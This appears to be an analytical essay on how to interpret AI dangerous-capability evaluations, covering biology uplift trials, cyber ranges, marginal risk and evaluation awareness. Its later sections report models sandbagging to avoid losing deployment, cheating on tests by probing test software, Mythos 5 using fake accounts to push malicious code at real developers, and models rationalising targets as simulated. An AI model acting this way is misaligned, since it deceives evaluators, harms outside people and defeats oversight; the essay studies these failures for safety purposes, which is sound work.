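The trial had much less power than its designers had planned because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The counts are more informative than the label "not significant", because the AI group did slightly worse, with four successes against the control group's five. With the best-fitting underlying success rate for each hypothesis, that result is about 0.4 times as probable if AI doubled the odds as if it had no effect. A reader who gave a doubling a 30% chance before seeing the result would lower that to about 14%.

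Hong and colleagues then fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. Unlike the main result, its estimate favored AI. The estimated rate of completing the core tasks was 1.32 times as high with AI as without (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that AI helped at all. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). The model can differ from the main result because it also uses the tasks that many people completed, and the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. So few people succeeded on the main measure that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead there too.

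The estimate deserves less weight if the tasks have little in common, because the statistical model lets the effect of AI vary between tasks but assumes that each task is some guide to the others. That assumption is reasonable if AI helps novices with laboratory work in general, but less so for someone who thinks assembling DNA is the main obstacle, since the AI group did slightly worse at that task and the AI models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues also chose the statistical model after seeing the data, so it is a weaker basis for a firm conclusion than the measure they had fixed in advance.

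People have therefore drawn several conclusions from the trial. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures but came with a modest benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* expresses "some confidence" that there was no large effect. A trial co-author writing for METR (2026) thinks the result should lower estimates of the risk from mid-2025 models, but also that such trials may understate what a model can do in the world. Many participants were slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. The co-author also stresses that the trial tested only novices, while AI might help teams of experts more.

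The best record of how people used the result comes from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before the results came out, the median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Afterwards, 65 of the forecasters re-estimated the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

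This resembles Kandel and Pearson's finding that analysts' forecasts can move in opposite directions after the same announcement. But differing interpretations of the trial may not explain the result here. Three months had passed, and the forecasters had also seen each other's estimates, so someone who started very low may have raised their estimate just to be closer to the others. The 30 who didn't change their estimates may also have had a good reason, since "human-caused" included laboratory accidents, and a trial of how AI helps novices provides little evidence about those.

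*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published the same month as the trial, found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The two results seem to conflict, but both can be correct because answering questions about laboratory work is a different task from doing it. Someone worried about written knowledge can cite this study, and someone worried about bench skills can cite the trial, without either misreading the evidence.

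### When a low score should reassure

Anyone who would be alarmed by a high score has to find a low one at least slightly reassuring. If dangerous models scored low exactly as often as harmless ones, they would also score high exactly as often. A high score would then be no evidence of danger, and testing would have no value. A sceptic can still say that better testers would have got more out of the model, or that a larger trial would have found an effect, and Meta's 5% shows that this is sometimes true.

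A low score can provide very little reassurance, though. If 20% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones score high on a test, a high score has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises a 10% probability of danger to 69%. A low score has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.99, or 0.81, and lowers it only to 8%. Such a test is worth running to detect danger, but a developer can't use a low score to justify a release. A sceptic can reasonably hold this view of many current tests, but should give the developer a rough estimate of the share of dangerous models that would be missed and explain what would lower it.

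A low score is stronger evidence that a model can't cause a particular harm when the test measures an ability that the harm requires. Google reasons this way about its multiple-choice biology questions, which cover knowledge that an attacker needs but that isn't sufficient for an attack. Google also thinks that poor results on its older hacking exercises rule out a model that could carry out whole cyberattacks unaided, but not one that makes human attackers much more efficient, because it could help with parts of an attack that the exercises leave out.

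The testers also need to show that they tried hard enough. They can keep adding attempts until the score stops rising, but this shows only that one method has reached its limit. Glazunov and Brand expected scores under Meta's original prompt to level off at about 50%, but GPT-4 Turbo reached 100% with better tools. The evidence is more convincing if several different methods level off at about the same score, especially if one belongs to an outside team that wanted to beat the developer's result. In an uplift trial, researchers could add a group that gets a human tutor. If even the tutor made no measurable difference, a null result for AI would be weak evidence that the AI doesn't help.

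A null result also has to be precise enough to rule out the effect that people fear, so they have to say how large that effect is. Active Site's upper limits of 2.35 and 2.62 make a fivefold improvement very unlikely but don't rule out a doubling. The trial should therefore reassure a reader who would restrict a model only for a fivefold improvement much more than one who would restrict it for a doubling. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial with a fivefold improvement, in which 25% of the AI group succeeded against 5% of the others. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.7%.

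A null result applies only to the models tested. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. Four new frontier models came out before it ended. METR's author suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use in between. By June 2026, Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic has also said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities they could not find elsewhere.

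## What a high score shows about real-world harm

When a model scores high on a dangerous capability evaluation, one reader may conclude that it could help someone carry out an attack. Another may conclude only that it can pass the test, and that an attacker would still lack the materials or hands-on skill, or would face defenders. Both can accept that the score is accurate and still disagree about how likely a harmless model would be to score as high.

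If a dangerous model would almost certainly score high, the likelihood ratio is roughly 1 divided by the probability that a harmless model would also score high. If one in ten harmless models scores high, a high score multiplies the odds of danger by about 10. If half of them do, it only doubles the odds, and if 95% do, it hardly changes them. In the virology example, the developer put the probability that a harmless model would score high at 60%, and the regulator put it at 10%.

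### Biology benchmarks and how quickly models outgrew them

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, looked at how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk. Question benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found nothing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether they had run any biological tests.

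Some common benchmarks are easier than others for a harmless model to pass. Many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark resemble a science quiz. In one part of LAB-Bench, models must find errors added to published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was much more informative. Its 322 questions, written with 57 expert virologists, focus on practical laboratory work, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The answers are meant to be impossible to find online, and virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

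In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most public biology benchmarks. By mid-2025, they clearly outscored the experts and were close to full marks on many of the benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when strong models' scores are too similar to show which model is better. Anthropic treated even the VCT as saturated by May 2025, because Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that it had judged not to need extra safeguards, already beat the expert average.

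Saturation pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1 because nearly every new model passes, whether it is dangerous or not. Ho and Berg also raise the more worrying possibility that the benchmarks are informative, and that nearly every new model passes because AI is just now making some amateurs capable of developing a biological weapon. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

Sceptics point out that written tests leave out two obstacles, the physical skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Ho and Berg accept both points but think sceptics may overstate them, because virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles and many people already have access to laboratories. Anthropic was unsure how much physical skill matters because the experts it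 surveyed disagreed.

Later research cast doubt on another possible obstacle, that a novice might not be able to get useful answers out of a knowledgeable model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people with limited training who used AI performed at or above expert level on computer-based problems. Active Site's trial suggests that the physical work was a greater obstacle.

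### Anthropic's extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had never used before. They included stronger security against theft of the model and classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or use weapons of mass destruction. The policy also required them if the company could not show that a model was far enough below that level, as was the case with Opus 4.

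Most of the tests behind the decision were what Anthropic calls rule-out evaluations. A poor result on one is meant to show that a model is below a capability threshold, but a good result does not settle whether the model has reached it. Rule-in evaluations are harder to pass, and passing one is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered a ratio of 2.8 or less an acceptable risk and 5 or more a significant one. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it was too close to 2.8 to rule out danger. That caution was sensible because the groups were small and both averages had a margin of 13 points.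 If the group without Opus 4 had scored 22.5%, the ratio would have been exactly 2.8.

Ho and Berg noticed that the upper mark, five times the control group's score, would be 125%. Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would require 105% if it means a difference of 80 percentage points. Unless the scale went above 100%, no model could have reached either mark with this control group, so evaluators could use the trial to clear a model but not to show that it was dangerous.

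The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the rule-in threshold of 0.8, and 0.72 on another, in the range where Anthropic wanted more evidence. Outside testers noted substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. But everyone in the planning trial made critical errors, including those with Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the decision as a precaution that the company might reverse after further testing. "We want to bias towards caution," Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, adding that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky. It helps to justify the precaution that customers could still use Opus 4, although the classifiers would block some legitimate requests by mistake. If missing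 a real danger is 50 times as bad as adding needless classifiers, the classifiers are worth adding once the probability of danger exceeds 1/51, or about 2%, so someone can be very doubtful about the danger and still want them.

The argument that Anthropic was too cautious rests on the real-world obstacles missing from the tests and on the weakness of the research. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), written before Anthropic's decision, examined whether the theories of how AI might help an attacker were sound and whether researchers could test them reliably. It found the existing studies immature and often speculative, and found no immediate risk from the models of the time. Ho and Berg agreed that company tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified because the same tests made the danger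 plausible.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, thought the danger had arrived earlier. They argued that much of what sceptics consider impossible to teach in words can be written down, and judged that three models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released with only its baseline protections. Brent and McKelvey wanted better benchmarks, but warned that it might already be too late for them to help.

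Brent and McKelvey's evidence concerns the accuracy of the guidance, and accurate guidance may not be enough for someone to succeed in the laboratory. The novices in Active Site's trial had newer models and were no more likely to complete the whole sequence of laboratory tasks than novices without them. Brent and McKelvey could reply that they were writing about motivated users, some of whom would have more skill or time than those novices.

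### How far experts said one benchmark would move them

Readers of evaluations rarely say in advance how much a result would change their minds. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to do this for the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the probability at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT by early 2026.

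Those two figures imply that the result would multiply the odds of an epidemic by about 5. This is close to a measured likelihood ratio, but it compares two medians, which may belong to different people, and it concerns an event in the world instead of a property of one model. Some experts may also have assumed that a model this good at virology would arrive with other dangerous abilities.

The experts should also have found the result surprising. Someone whose estimate would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% after the result can have given it at most a 20% chance, because a posterior can't be more than the prior divided by the probability of the result. Most participants did think it would take until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, which helped create the VCT, checked OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already matched the top team by April 2025.

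If the experts meant what they said, their estimates should then have risen to about 1.5%. Nobody appears to have asked the same people again, but Parry and colleagues put a similar question to a different group later in 2025, before those forecasters learned the results of the laboratory trial. The median was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The new group may have been less worried to begin with. Or people may take a benchmark less seriously once a model has passed it, in which case what they say in advance would be a poor guide to how they will interpret the result.

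Better safeguards could be another reason. The experts in the first study put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. An expert could therefore find the score alarming and still expect little harm. By late 2025 some companies had added such safeguards, but none as complete as those the experts had been asked to imagine.

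The forecasters in the second study also started from very different estimates of the risk. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. A likelihood ratio of 5 would move someone at 0.005% to 0.025%, and someone at 1% to almost 5%. Because their priors are so far apart, these two people could agree about what the benchmark shows and still disagree about whether to act on it.

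### Networks with and without defenders

Cybersecurity tests can include some of the obstacles a real attacker would face. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Three months later, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the same range. According to NIST, it reached step 17 on average and completed the range in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged step 28.5.

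The range has no active defenders, and its builders deliberately included a route that an attacker could follow. A sceptic could therefore argue that solving it shows little about whether a model could attack a well-run company. The two institutes appropriately concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), is a more secure network with no planted route. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run they finished, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models started without login details for the network and had to take control of its research section. To do this, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments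 and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted route | Yes | No |
| Defensive tools | None | Automated endpoint protection, single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators |
| Anyone responding to alerts | No | No |
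| Other gaps | No penalty for setting off alerts | A Windows feature that protects passwords was off, the software lacked recent updates, and a router was misconfigured |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours, longer than the headline suggests, and cost $168. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time, so the true rate on this network is probably higher than 78%. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show how the model would do on other networks.

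Some features of the Zero Energy test made the attack easier than it would be on a real network, and others made it harder. The router fault let the models skip a stage by making their connections appear to come from inside the network, and a security team might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours. But Zero Energy had no ordinary users to trick and none of the old, forgotten systems that accumulate in real companies, both of which make many real networks easier to attack. AISI also thought that bigger budgets, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the results.

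Some cyber tests use real targets, so their results are harder for a sceptic to dismiss. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Finding such a flaw is already a step in a real attack, whereas someone with a correct answer about virology would still have much to do before producing a virus.

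Cyber benchmarks also saturate. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. In July 2026, the most capable models got as far as running their own code on about 20 of its 41 tasks. OpenAI then reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an Italian blog post, says the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, the 100% overstates how easily the model could attack up-to-date software.

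OpenAI and the British government both took the high scores seriously but responded differently. In August, before the release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in its framework, as Anthropic had been unable to rule out danger from Opus 4. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited group of organisations and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users within days. According to Fortune, it also said that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse inappropriate requests. AISI had tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so its result does not contradict OpenAI's decision to release Astra, which depended on how well those safeguards work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to prepare. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability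 demands a response* (2026) describes frontier models' progress as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations".

### Marginal and absolute risk

A developer whose model scores high often replies that other models can do the same, as Anthropic did about Fable 5. This argument concerns marginal risk, which is the harm the model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Absolute risk is all the harm people could do with the model, including harm they could have done some other way.

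Kimi K3's result on The Last Ones shows how much the two can differ. Four publicly released closed models had already solved the range, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. The table uses invented probabilities for the finding that Kimi K3 solved it at least once in ten attempts.

| Claim about Kimi K3 | Chance of a solve if true | Chance of a solve if false | Likelihood ratio | A 10% estimate becomes |
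|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is more dangerous than models already on the market | 100% | 90% | 1.1 | 11% |
| It can attack a small, weakly defended network unaided | 90% | 5% | 18 | 67% |

If accepted models produce the same result as a new model, that result is almost no evidence that the new model is exceptionally dangerous, but it can be strong evidence that the model is dangerous in absolute terms. If the new model succeeds once in ten attempts and accepted models succeed six or seven times, the result is evidence against exceptional danger. A developer considering whether the model is exceptionally dangerous and a regulator considering whether it is dangerous in absolute terms can therefore both be right.

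The regulator may add that the accepted models are dangerous too. Many of them came out when tests were easier or without proper testing, so being on the market doesn't show that they are harmless. Brent and McKelvey argue this way about the 2024 models. On this view, the long list of models with the same capability, which the developer cites as reassurance, should make everyone more worried.

Marginal comparisons can also let risk accumulate. Suppose a regulator allows any model that is at most 1.25 times as useful to an attacker as the best one already available. Five releases, each 1.2 times as useful as the last, would all pass, and the fifth would be about 2.5 times as useful as the model before the first. Anthropic avoided this in 2025 by measuring success against the tools available in 2023. On its planning trial, uplift was 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Comparing Opus 4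 only with Sonnet 3.7, its predecessor, would have shown it to be about 1.65 times as helpful and missed much of the increase since 2023.

Experience with the accepted models could show which side is right, but it is far more useful in cybersecurity than in biology. The chance of a year without a major epidemic is 99.7% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if the risk is 1.5%. Even ten such years would lower the odds that the risk is 1.5% rather than 0.3% by only about 11%. A developer therefore can't cite the absence of an epidemic as evidence that high virology scores are harmless.

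Cyberattacks happen every day, so changes in their number show up sooner. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in September 2026, five months after a model first completed The Last Ones, software makers were issuing security updates at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

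The attacks support the regulator's claim that models already in circulation can do harm. They give less support to restricting the newest model, because the attackers did not need exceptional abilities. Withdrawing one model, however dangerous, protects almost nobody if every rival with the same abilities stays available. A regulator who calls the accepted models dangerous too should want rules for all of them, though models whose weights people have already downloaded can no longer be recalled.

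A model's risk also depends on whether attackers can use its capabilities. The institutes tested the closed American models with their safeguards off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within days. Kimi K3 may therefore add more risk than the American models, despite its lower score, when a criminal can't get past the American safeguards.

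## Whether behaviour in a test carries over to use

The risk a model poses also depends on whether it causes harm without being asked to. Developers and institutes test this by giving a model a task and a chance to misbehave. Models increasingly recognise such tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well in a test it has recognised may not behave well elsewhere.

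### When good behaviour is not evidence

Call a model unsafe if it would sometimes take seriously harmful actions in ordinary use that nobody had authorised. Suppose that a safe model always behaves well in a test, and that an unsafe model does so whenever it recognises the test. Write *r* for the probability that an unsafe model recognises the test, and *c* for the probability that it behaves well anyway if it doesn't. The two likelihoods are:

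P(good behaviour, if safe) = 1

P(good behaviour, if unsafe) = r + (1 − r) × c

The likelihood ratio is therefore *r* + (1 − *r*) × *c*. If unsafe models always recognise the test, *r* and the ratio are both 1. Safe and unsafe models then behave identically in the test, and a reader who gave the model a 30% chance of being unsafe should still give it 30% after seeing the result.

A developer and a regulator could disagree only about *r*, the probability that an unsafe model recognises the test. Suppose both start with a 30% probability that the model is unsafe, and both would restrict it above 25%. Both also think the test catches every unsafe model that fails to recognise it, so *c* is zero. If the developer puts *r* at 10%, a good result lowers the developer's odds that the model is unsafe from 3/7 to 3/7 × 0.1, a probability of about 4%. If the regulator puts *r* at 90%, the same result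 lowers the regulator's probability only to about 28%, so the regulator still wants the model restricted and the developer does not.

More test runs help only if the runs differ in the cues that reveal they are tests. Suppose an unsafe model recognises 90% of scenarios as tests, each independently of the others, and misbehaves in 60% of the rest. It then misbehaves in 6% of all runs, and has only a 0.2% chance (0.94¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 runs without misbehaving. But if the same cue reveals every scenario to be a test, the model will recognise either all of them or none, and 100 clean runs provide little more evidence than one.

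Anthropic has in effect argued that *r* is low. According to the AI safety group Redwood Research, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview. METR was less sure about an earlier model, Opus 4.6. The blog post *where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that METR answered "Uncertain" when asked whether it agreed that the model could not hide misaligned goals, because artificial temptations are less informative when a model can recognise them. The post adds that researchers who examined the internals of a Mythos model found it recognising tests without mentioning this in its reasoning. Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions being tested therefore gives only a lower limit for *r*.

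### Scores that are too low or too high

A dangerous model may also score low because it recognised the test and held back, which researchers call sandbagging. In the earlier hacking example, the developer thought only 10% of dangerous models would score low, so after a low score it lowered its estimate of the chance that the model was dangerous from 30% to 5%. If half of dangerous models would hold back, and the testers missed 10% of the others, 55% would score low, and the developer should lower its estimate only to 21%.

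According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and deliberately underperformed to avoid losing its deployment. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

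Holding back can only lower a score, so a high score is still good evidence of ability unless the model cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it had examined for cheating on cyber tasks had tried it. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). For instance, models searched the web for answers or probed the software that ran the test. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

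Cheating is also evidence about behaviour. It's hard to say how far that behaviour carries over to use, because it doesn't carry over reliably even from one test to another. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of the July runs, but it never went through with an attack on outsiders in simulations that AISI reported in October.

### Two analyses of one incident

Days after AISI published its cheating results, its cyber tests produced a more serious case. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and turned off the safeguards that block hacking. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code accepted into software maintained by a developer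 unconnected to the test, and used fake accounts to press for approval. It described the people it was targeting as "personas". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

According to figures in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI had done a total of 122 runs across seven models. Apart from Claude Mythos 5, only GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions, in a single run.

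Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis on 23 October. Anthropic studied the transcript of the worst run in depth, then went through the other eight. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments on the worst run. AISI's researchers returned to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 details which indicated that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the internet. Separately, they asked it whether carrying on would harm a real person.

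After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 edits. With a further section containing an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Asking a model whether an action would be wrong is therefore a poor test of whether it will take that action.

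In both analyses, Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models compared, and newer models behaved much better. The two teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. METR is due to review the incident independently.

### Why newer models behaved better

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model stopped short of trying, AISI recorded the main reason found in the model's reasoning.

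| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
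| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about why Anthropic's newer models did better. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. AISI's report confirms this account of its own view. In it, Järviniemi and colleagues write that they "cannot confidently attribute" the improvement to better alignment rather than greater awareness of being tested. The two positions differ more in emphasis than they contradict each other, because training may have contributed even if AISI can't be confident that it did.

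The difference may come from the two bodies' information and interests rather than from how they interpret tests. They had the same transcripts, but Anthropic knows how it trained each model, and AISI lists its lack of that information as a limitation. Anthropic also has an interest in crediting its training.

AISI has good reason for its caution. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did this much more often. But Mythos 5 identified an alignment test 45% of the time when asked afterwards what the exercise was for. The 2% figure may therefore understate how often it detected a possible test, or the question may have prompted the answer.

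But test awareness could explain the whole improvement only if Mythos 5.1 recognised the test almost every time. If it were just as aggressive as Mythos 5 when it didn't recognise a test, and never attacked when it did, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to bring the rate down from 60% to 0.3%. That could happen if all the simulations share a giveaway, but it seems unlikely, and training probably explains some of the fall.

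The improvement looks less secure in replays of the July incident, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack, even though both had almost never attacked in the 100 exercises. The replays began with the attack already under way, so the newer models may have become better at not starting an attack than at stopping one. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked in either experiment, and Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness of the test may partly explain why it didn't attack in the replays.

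GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, which may also explain its clean record in the exercises. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further.

### Bad behaviour in a setting the model calls simulated

Models may also behave worse in a test than in use because they think no real person would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model states in its reasoning that the setting is simulated.

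The main argument is that models are often wrong about whether a target is simulated, as Mythos 5 was in July. It often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. AISI catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was simulated and so allowed the model to carry on. AISI calls this a form of motivated reasoning.

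Models also sometimes misidentify real work as a simulation. OpenAI found this in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. At that rate, a million real sessions would include 7,600 misidentified ones. If the developer also ran 10,000 simulated tests and the model recognised every one, 43% of the sessions it identified as simulations would still be real.

The opposing argument is that if a model attacks in what it takes to be a game, this shows only how it behaves in games. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest, according to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*. In their words, the effect of recognising a test "depends on what the model thinks the environment is for". This fits OpenAI and Apollo's earlier finding, in 2025, that reasoning about being evaluated reduced a model's covert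 actions. Suspecting a test may make a model behave better if it thinks its conduct is being tested, but worse if it thinks the test is of its hacking.

In Bayesian terms, the opposing argument is that safe models also have a high probability of misbehaving in the simulation. If a model has a 10% probability of being unsafe before the test, and 60% of unsafe models and 50% of safe ones would attack in the simulation, an attack raises that probability only to 12%. If only 5% of safe models would attack, it raises the probability to 57%.

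UK AISI's own statements give the argument some support. In August it wrote that its design choices had contributed to the incident to some degree, and that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The argument is also fairly strong for GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning in 89% of the simulated exercises included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. It is weaker for Mythos 5, whose reasoning included one in less than 10% and more often described the online services it reached as real than as simulated.

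It also assumes that a model can tell a game from the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during a test. Their actions were more excusable, because the testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access and had connected them to the internet by mistake. But a model in ordinary use can also receive false information about where it is. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of these incidents.

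### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Evaluators need to measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often the model recognises one. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, gives a figure for frequency. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without one, a reader can't tell whether awareness prevented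 an attack or only made an answer more polite.

The simplest way to check whether behaviour in a test carries over to use is to run the same test twice and mention in only one version that it is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, by adding one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment. The added line might also have worked as an instruction, since it implied that somebody cared how the model behaved. A third version that asked for good conduct without mentioning a test would help to separate the effect of an instruction from the effect of knowing about the test.

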